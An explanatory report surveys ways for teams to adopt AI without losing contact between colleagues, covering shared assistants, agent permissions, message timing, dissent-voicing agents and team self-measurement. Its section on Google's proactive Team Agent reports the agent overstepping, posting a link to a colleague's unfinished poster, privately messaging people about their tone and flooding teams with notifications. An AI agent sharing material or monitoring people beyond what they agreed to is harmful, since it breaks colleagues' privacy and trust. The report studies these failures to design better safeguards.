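A company that wants to use AI without losing contact between colleagues can change the software or the team's habits. Researchers and developers have suggested both kinds of change, but often without testing them. In the table, "work" means that researchers compared the remedy with an alternative among employees, "laboratory" means that they tried it with volunteers or students, and "proposed" means that the idea rests on interviews, observation or reasoning.

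| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI use visible | Colleagues don't learn what someone asked an AI | Laboratory |
| Consent, separate permissions and autonomy earned in stages | An agent acts on something it has misread | Proposed |
| An agent that draws in quiet members | Some people say little | Laboratory (a university course) |
| Limits on when an AI speaks | Messages arrive at the wrong moment | Laboratory, for timing only |
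| Naming the colleague who knows | An answer hides the person behind it | Proposed |
| Prompting together | Private AI sessions start from different assumptions | Work (a training day) |
| An AI that voices objections | Junior members keep quiet | Laboratory |
| Agreements on which questions go to people | Useful questions go to an AI | Proposed |
| Protected time for mentoring and review | Junior staff get less teaching | Proposed |
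| Introducing the tool to whole teams | Members take up AI separately | Proposed |

### Making AI use visible

In the scenario experiment by Chow and colleagues, private AI use lowered people's desire to ask a colleague much more than visible use did. An obvious remedy is to put the AI where colleagues can read the exchange.

Anthropic released a product of this kind in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), each Slack channel gets one Claude that everybody in the channel shares. Anyone can tag it with a request, see what it is working on, and continue where a colleague stopped. It remembers relevant information from the channel, so people don't have to explain the project each time. Administrators choose which tools and data it can access from each channel, and can view a log of every task and who requested it.

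This helps only if colleagues read the channel. If all six people in the release team give Claude several tasks a day, the payments developer may stop looking at the results and miss the question about failed cards. Lindley and colleagues saw a similar problem in a small scientific team that kept its notes, specifications and earlier work in a shared store for people and AI agents. Members didn't always check the store for updates, and it didn't highlight changes.

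According to Anthropic's documentation, people can also keep requests out of their team's view by sending Claude private one-to-one messages, unless an administrator turns this off. Two of the three employees described in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) also work with Claude in a private channel. A company could forbid private requests, but employees who don't want to look ignorant might then open another chatbot or not ask at all.

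A visible request can also replace a conversation. In one of Todorova's examples, a product marketer's colleagues had exchanged more than 15 messages, some tense, about what document a salesperson needed. Instead of trying to settle this, the marketer asked Claude to write the document from the thread. The first draft took two minutes but was skewed because part of the thread was missing. She went through four versions in about 45 minutes before sending the document to the product lead.

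Anthropic reports that its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code. This figure shows heavy use of a shared assistant but doesn't measure whether the team coordinates better. In a laboratory study, *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026), pairs wrote persuasive essays in a shared document, with different amounts of information about each other's requests to an AI. Writers preferred the versions that revealed more because they could follow what their partner was doing, though they also saw drawbacks. Other research is hard to use here because it rarely specifies who can see the AI's contributions. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, found this information in only 20 of 86 records.

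### A proactive agent in more than 20 teams

Claude Tag has an optional setting that lets it send messages without being asked. Google's Team Agent could act unprompted from the start. Over five months, it wrote more than 11,000 responses across more than 20 teams, in conversations totaling more than 41,000 turns. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams in June and July 2026 and published their findings in September.

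People used the agent to summarise discussions, schedule meetings and connect related projects, and one called it a "lifesaver". When a technical lead asked for a design document, the agent found a colleague's, which had got lost in the chat after being posted a month earlier, and the lead approved the document. When two people were filling a 1,500-person channel with their own discussion, the agent suggested that they move to a side thread.

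The agent's worst mistakes came from not accounting for how people treat documents and each other. It assumed every file in a shared folder was current. In one team, it commented on every supposed error or mismatch it found, and developers arrived the next morning to a batch of notifications that distracted them from their work. It turned brainstorming sessions into documents that nobody opened, and tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When a participant told colleagues that his or her poster was going well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished version.

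The agent also mistook lively debate for conflict and proposed meetings to resolve it. One participant pointed out that two colleagues then have the awkward task of turning down a meeting with each other that neither wanted. Another described a "bystander effect" in which colleagues saw the agent react to a call for help, assumed that somebody was handling the problem, and didn't reply.

The agent sent private messages about people's tone, including one about a sarcastic joke, and several participants felt watched. Some people discussed sensitive matters such as hiring in chats without the agent, and one suspected that the whole team was using its channel less. If this happens often, people will see less of the conversation that the agent is meant to help them follow.

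The interviews can't show how common any of these problems were. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with positive and negative opinions, and four of the 17 interviewees had used the agent for only a week. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, although separate researchers ran and analysed the interviews.

Better record-keeping alone may not stop an agent from relying on outdated documents. Lindley and colleagues put their own goals, instructions and meeting transcripts into a repository that AI agents could search. The written goals often stayed the same while the researchers' thinking changed, and with 186 transcripts it was hard to tell what an agent was relying on. Someone still had to do the coordination work of continually marking what was current.

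### Consent, permissions and earned autonomy

Qadri and colleagues propose three main changes: teams should decide for themselves whether to admit an agent, software should give agents their own kind of permissions, and an agent should gain autonomy in stages.

Every member signed a consent agreement before Team Agent joined their team, and each team could list the people the agent was allowed to message privately. Yet one participant couldn't remember anybody agreeing to private messages, and another felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us". Evidently, people can sign without knowing what the administrator has switched on. Showing members the actual settings and letting them change their minds after a few weeks would probably help more.

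Teams gave Team Agent access to files much as they would give it to a colleague, but a colleague knows that being able to open a poster doesn't mean they may show it to others. Software could therefore give an agent separate rights to read, quote, share and edit files. Qadri and colleagues also want software to mark actions that an AI started and make them easy to undo.

Tighter limits on what an agent shares can make it less useful. Google's developers kept their agent's private conversations out of the group chat, and some participants missed being able to tell it something in confidence and have it act on that in the group, as a good project manager would. The right limits are also hard to define. One participant said that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information to share widely.

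Teams can give an agent autonomy in stages, as they do with a new employee. In the release team, the agent might spend a month answering only when someone tags it. It could then draft bug reports for the tester to approve, and later file them itself. Some of Google's teams had already confined their agent to low-risk tasks inside their own chat, where they could easily correct it.

This works less well for an AI than for a person, because success at one task is weak evidence of success at the next. A participant noted that the agent could be very good at debugging and still get all the social norms wrong, a combination that is rare in people. The release team should therefore extend its agent's freedom one task at a time, and even a hundred accurate bug reports would not justify letting it message the vice president. Checking each stage also takes time, and much of that work could fall to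 the people who already review everyone else's output.

### An agent with a narrower job

Another approach is to give an agent one social task and little else. Nixon and colleagues did this in their five-week study of student teams, where one agent challenged quick agreement and the other drew in quieter members. Software monitored the chat for conditions such as a member falling silent, and prompted the AI to speak when they occurred. The researchers didn't let the second agent propose solutions or judge ideas.

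Students rated the inclusive agent less helpful in every session the researchers analysed, but their ratings of their team's collaboration overtook the other teams' ratings. The positive words students used in spoken reflections followed the same pattern, which makes the result more credible than it would be from a questionnaire alone. The estimated difference in trend was large (1.30 standard deviations), but the margin of error runs from 0.25 to 2.35.

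A company that had asked employees after the first week which agent was more useful would have chosen the challenger. The study therefore gives a good reason to measure an agent's popularity and the team's collaboration separately, and more than once. It is weaker evidence for the inclusive agent, because the sessions were chats of about ten minutes, the researchers revised both agents after the first session, and they excluded another session from the analysis after a technical fault.

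The students also expressed less agreement and used less social language when replying to an agent than when replying to each other. An agent may be able to invite a quiet designer into the discussion, but his colleagues still have to respond in a way that encourages him to speak again.

### Deciding when an AI should speak

Even a useful message can disrupt a conversation if it comes at the wrong moment. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined the timing of messages separately from their content. They had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four, either about research or about planning a trip or event. Participants then wrote 384 factual messages that would have helped, such as an explanation or a price. Each group member marked the best point for a message and the range of acceptable points.

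People agreed fairly well about the range of acceptable moments to post a message, but not about the best one. For 77% of the messages, there was at least one point that everybody accepted, but only 30% had a point that everybody chose as best. Wang and colleagues then asked 15 AI models when to post each message, and asked the same of people who hadn't taken part in the conversations.

| Who chose the moment | Matched somebody's best point | Posted before anybody wanted it |
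|---|---|---|
| AI models, with the whole conversation | 57.8% | — |
| AI models, deciding live | 19.0% | 46.4% |
| Outsiders, deciding live | 23.7% | 39.7% |

The models could recognise a good moment to post afterwards, but when they had to decide live, they posted nearly half of the messages too soon and hardly ever posted too late. 93% of their stated reasons for posting addressed only whether the message was relevant to the current topic, and almost none mentioned waiting. Letting them see the next five messages before deciding raised their success rate only to 22.4%.

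The model figures are averages, however, so a company that picks its model carefully may get much better timing than they suggest. When deciding live, the best model found somebody's preferred moment 32.8% of the time. The outsiders did worse than that, so the task is hard for people too.

A team can limit an agent without waiting for better models. It can require a tag before the agent speaks, or cap its share of the messages, as Nixon and colleagues did. But a cap doesn't fix the timing, because an agent limited to three messages can still send them all too early. An agent that has to wait for a tag may find the double charge and not report it. The release team might let the agent interrupt immediately about a fault that could cost customers money, but have it hold reminders about icons until the discussion pauses. Wang and colleagues measured only whether the timing matched people's wishes,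 so their experiment doesn't show whether such rules improve coordination.

The limits should probably be stricter in spoken meetings. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes an AI that listens to group conversations and speaks in them, points out that a spoken remark takes up everyone's time and displaces whoever might have spoken next. People on a call can't skip an unwelcome remark the way they can scroll past a chat message.

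### Naming the colleague who knows

An assistant with access to company records could answer the app developer's question about failed cards and add that the payments developer wrote the retry code. He would then learn what payment apps usually do and whom to ask. This design is meant to protect the team's transactive memory without having him interrupt a colleague with every small question.

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* proposes a related design in which an AI sends claims to the teammate with the right expertise and translates them into terms that person understands. It offers a hypothesis for later experiments that people would then complain less often about material they can't understand.

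Todorova gives two examples of such routing. On Anthropic's legal team, a lawyer set up a channel where Claude checks marketing material before its release. Claude tries to resolve each problem with the person who posted the document, then tags the right lawyer for whatever still needs legal approval. Todorova reports that reviews now take 30 minutes instead of a day or longer. In the other example, an employee used Claude to search old messages for everyone who had asked for a new feature on a customer's behalf. In 26 minutes she had a list of about 24 accounts and the colleague who had made each request, so she could notify those colleagues directly.

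These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, with no comparison group. In both tasks, it was also fairly clear who the right person was, either the lawyer for a product or the author of a request. It is harder to identify who knows why customers abandon the instalment screen, since the support writer may know from phone calls that left no record. An assistant could also keep recommending someone who changed jobs a year ago.

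An assistant that names colleagues in its answers can send everyone to the same expert. If every answer about payments ends with the payments developer's name, she may get more requests than before. The assistant could tell people when the document is enough and when they need her judgement, but it will sometimes get this wrong. A company could test the idea by giving half its teams an assistant that names colleagues and the other half the same assistant without names. It should measure the experts' workload as well as how many new contacts people make.

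### Prompting together

When teammates use AI separately, each may give it different assumptions about the task. Prompting together means they discuss and write the request as a group.

The scientific team that Lindley and colleagues followed did this with "question loops". Before the AI wrote any analysis, it asked the team one question at a time about the study, and the members talked through the answers. Three people gave three different answers to one question, and they could then settle the disagreement before doing any work that depended on it. In the release team, the AI might ask what should happen if a customer pays with a second card before the retry. The designer, the payments developer and the support writer might well find that they have each made a different assumption.

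The software took requests from one person at a time, so one member often typed while the others commented. The record showed what the team had decided but left out much of the reasoning. People who joined later often couldn't tell why the team had made a decision, and the AI lacked that information too.

Han, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *When Teams Embrace AI*, saw similar benefits and drawbacks among nine pairs of design and performance students who used an image generator to plan a stage set. Working on requests together helped the pairs understand each other and agree. It also took effort, and talking about how to word a request could distract them from the design.

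Farach and colleagues ran the largest test, the field experiment in which pairs of employees at a retailer did worse with a set procedure for using AI together. The procedure was to meet on a video call, discuss a plan aloud, and then ask Microsoft's Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript. The pairs had 30 minutes. Of the 97 pairs told to follow the procedure, 71 produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 pairs who could work as they liked. Their documents averaged 10.7 out of 22, against 15.6 for the other pairs.

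Several problems made this an unfavourable test of the idea. Of the 165 people who reported what they did, 77 couldn't meet their partner and only 37 used the AI jointly as instructed. All the pairs assigned the procedure worked in the afternoon, and all the others worked in the morning. An AI model graded the documents and gave longer ones higher scores, and adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. But even the pairs who followed the procedure scored lower than pairs who weren't assigned it, so technical trouble probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

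The experiment also didn't measure whether partners understood each other better afterwards, which is the main benefit the scientific team described. Prompting together seems most promising before work starts, for decisions that people may interpret differently. It looks like a poor way to draft a document in half an hour.

### An AI that voices objections

In a team with a strong hierarchy, a junior member may see a problem and keep quiet. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested two ways an AI might help. They formed 24 groups of four and randomly assigned one person in each to be the "junior" and the other three to be "seniors". The groups discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire. Their instructions led the junior to prefer a different option from the seniors.

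In one version, the AI regularly raised its own counterarguments as questions. In the other, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which the AI reworded and posted as its own objection. The researchers expected this disguise to make juniors feel safer. The table shows the juniors' average ratings.

| Juniors' rating of | No AI | AI raises its own objections | AI also passes on the junior's |
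|---|---|---|---|
| Their experience of the decision | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

Psychological safety means feeling able to speak up without suffering for it. Juniors had a better experience when the AI raised its own objections, partly because they no longer felt alone in disagreeing. Having the AI pass on juniors' messages backfired because seniors found it easy to dismiss an opinion that seemed to come from an AI, and the juniors had to watch them do it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

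The groups' final decisions were largely the same in either case, so the AI's objections may have made juniors more comfortable without getting anyone to take their information into account. The experiment is only a rough guide to how a real junior would feel in front of a real boss, because it had just 24 juniors, all given the role minutes earlier.

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 905 people in ten-minute, three-member chats, some of which included AI members that the researchers hadn't announced. AI members that kept challenging the others lowered psychological safety and the quality of discussion, while supportive ones improved the discussion. The two experiments' results would be consistent if people tolerate an occasional question from an AI they know is an AI better than a teammate who objects to everything,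 but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

For a release team, an AI that asks before each launch whether anyone knows a reason to wait may be safer than one that argues for waiting. If a tester has told the AI privately that phones are freezing, it should probably encourage her to raise the fault herself so that her colleagues can ask her how often it happens.

### Agreements on which questions go to people

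A team can keep its private assistants and still agree on when to ask a colleague. Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams negotiate rules for their agents, including actions that only people may take and spaces that no agent can enter. A single rule for a whole company would be hard to write because people disagree about what agents should do. In the interviews, several participants thought that only a person should give feedback on someone's work or behaviour, but one manager would welcome an agent that pointed out the manager's own mistakes when nobody else dared to.

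*Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar wish among 27 freelancers who took part in design sessions in 2024. They wanted an "auxiliary" AI that people guide and that leaves room for "productive friction" between collaborators. This is more a goal than a rule that a busy team could follow.

The app developer couldn't tell that his question about failed cards was important, so a workable rule has to depend on something people can recognize before they ask. For example, the team might agree to post any question about what a customer pays, or about a part someone else is building, in the channel even if an AI has already answered it. The developer could then post the AI's answer and ask whether it fits this app.

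Such a rule might also make asking less embarrassing, since he would be following an agreement instead of admitting ignorance. But it would cover many questions that turn out to be trivial, and people under pressure would be tempted to skip it. After a month, the team could look at which questions had changed somebody's work and narrow the rule to questions like those.

### Protected time for mentoring and review

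If junior staff ask fewer questions, senior colleagues have fewer natural chances to teach them, so a team can set aside time for teaching. The best argument for doing so comes from the retailer where engineers who sat near their teammates got more feedback and later wrote better code. The firm relied largely on goodwill for that teaching, and voluntary teaching is easily dropped when AI raises everyone's expected output.

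In the release team, the payments developer might spend an hour a week explaining to the app developer, without asking the AI, what his AI-written code does and what could make it fail. His explanations would show her where he needs help, which finished code may no longer do. The sessions would take 2.5% of a 40-hour week for each of them, and the benefit might not show for months.

Scheduled sessions can't fully replace unplanned questions. By Friday, the app developer may have forgotten the doubt he had on Tuesday, or already built on the wrong answer. One participant in Google's study wanted people to keep tasks that would help them improve and take on more responsibility, which gives some support for leaving difficult work to humans. But this is one person's view, and the retailer's data predate today's AI systems, so neither shows that an hour of protected time would work.

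Review needs protected time too, because AI can produce material faster than a team can check it. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* proposes that an AI release its output in batches, or wait until somebody has confirmed reading the last batch. Another proposal is to record who made each decision, so that colleagues know whom to challenge. Both would reduce the speed that people use AI to gain.

### Introducing the tool to whole teams

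When one person on a team gets an AI assistant, that person's habits change and the others have to guess how. Cisco concluded from its own staff data that AI can isolate people who adopt it individually. A team that adopts AI together can agree on where to use it, what to disclose and who checks the results. Team members can also compare mistakes they might otherwise hide.

Introducing an agent to a whole team can conflict with individual consent. If each member of a six-person team has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all six will agree only 53% of the time. The team could go ahead against a member's wishes, which might produce the resentment that Google's researchers encountered. Or it could keep the agent out of some channels, but then not everyone would see the same exchanges.

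Companies with many teams could study how AI assistants affect coordination as they introduce them, at little extra cost. They could choose by lottery which teams start first, then compare those teams with the ones still waiting. They could also give some teams a shared assistant and others private ones. The lottery would delay the tool for some employees, but most large companies introduce software in stages anyway.

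### How a team can check itself

If a team only asks its members whether AI saves them time, they will probably say yes, even if coordination is getting worse. The team would learn more from four simple measures. Taking them before the tool arrives, after about three months and again after a year would help catch damage to skills or shared knowledge, which can appear later than gains in speed.

| What to measure | How to measure it | What would be a warning |
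|---|---|---|
| Who asks whom | For one week, each person notes whom they asked for help, and about what | A link disappears between people whose work still depends on each other |
| Rework | Count finished tasks that someone has to reopen, as a share of all finished tasks | The share rises, especially because of misunderstandings |
| Late conflicts | Count clashes between two people's work that the team finds only after testing starts | More clashes, or later discovery |
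| Who knows what | Each person privately names whom they would ask about ten topics | Fewer people name the colleague who really knows |

The last measure tests transactive memory directly. Before scoring it, the release team has to agree on who knows most about each topic. If every topic has a different expert from the five colleagues' own fields, those five give 50 answers in total. If 41 are right before the assistant arrives and 33 are right a year later, the team has lost some of its knowledge of who knows what, even if nobody has noticed. The topics should include new ones, such as the latest bank rule, because people can keep naming the right person for old topics from memory.

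Teams should measure rework as a share of all tasks, because AI may increase the number of tasks. If a team reopened 8 of 40 tasks before and reopens 12 of 60 now, it has more rework, but the rate is still 20%. Members should also record why they reopened each task, because rework can result from customers changing their minds rather than from a coordination failure, such as a help page that describes a cancelled feature.

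The measures are most useful together. If people ask each other fewer questions but still name the right experts, and late conflicts don't increase, the team probably didn't need the missing questions. If people get worse at naming experts and late conflicts increase, the private assistants may have replaced exchanges that the team needed. If questions increase but most go to the payments developer, the team may be better connected and still have a bottleneck.

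A single team can't learn much from a few bad weeks. A team that averages two late conflicts per release will find four or more in about one release out of seven by chance alone, so it should look at what caused each conflict before blaming the AI. A company can pool the counts from many teams if they all define a late conflict the same way.

Measuring who asks whom can discourage people from asking, particularly if managers use the results to judge them. Participants in Google's study felt watched by an agent that read their chat. A short diary that people fill in themselves will miss some questions, but it includes those asked aloud, and the team can discuss the totals without showing anyone's messages to a manager.
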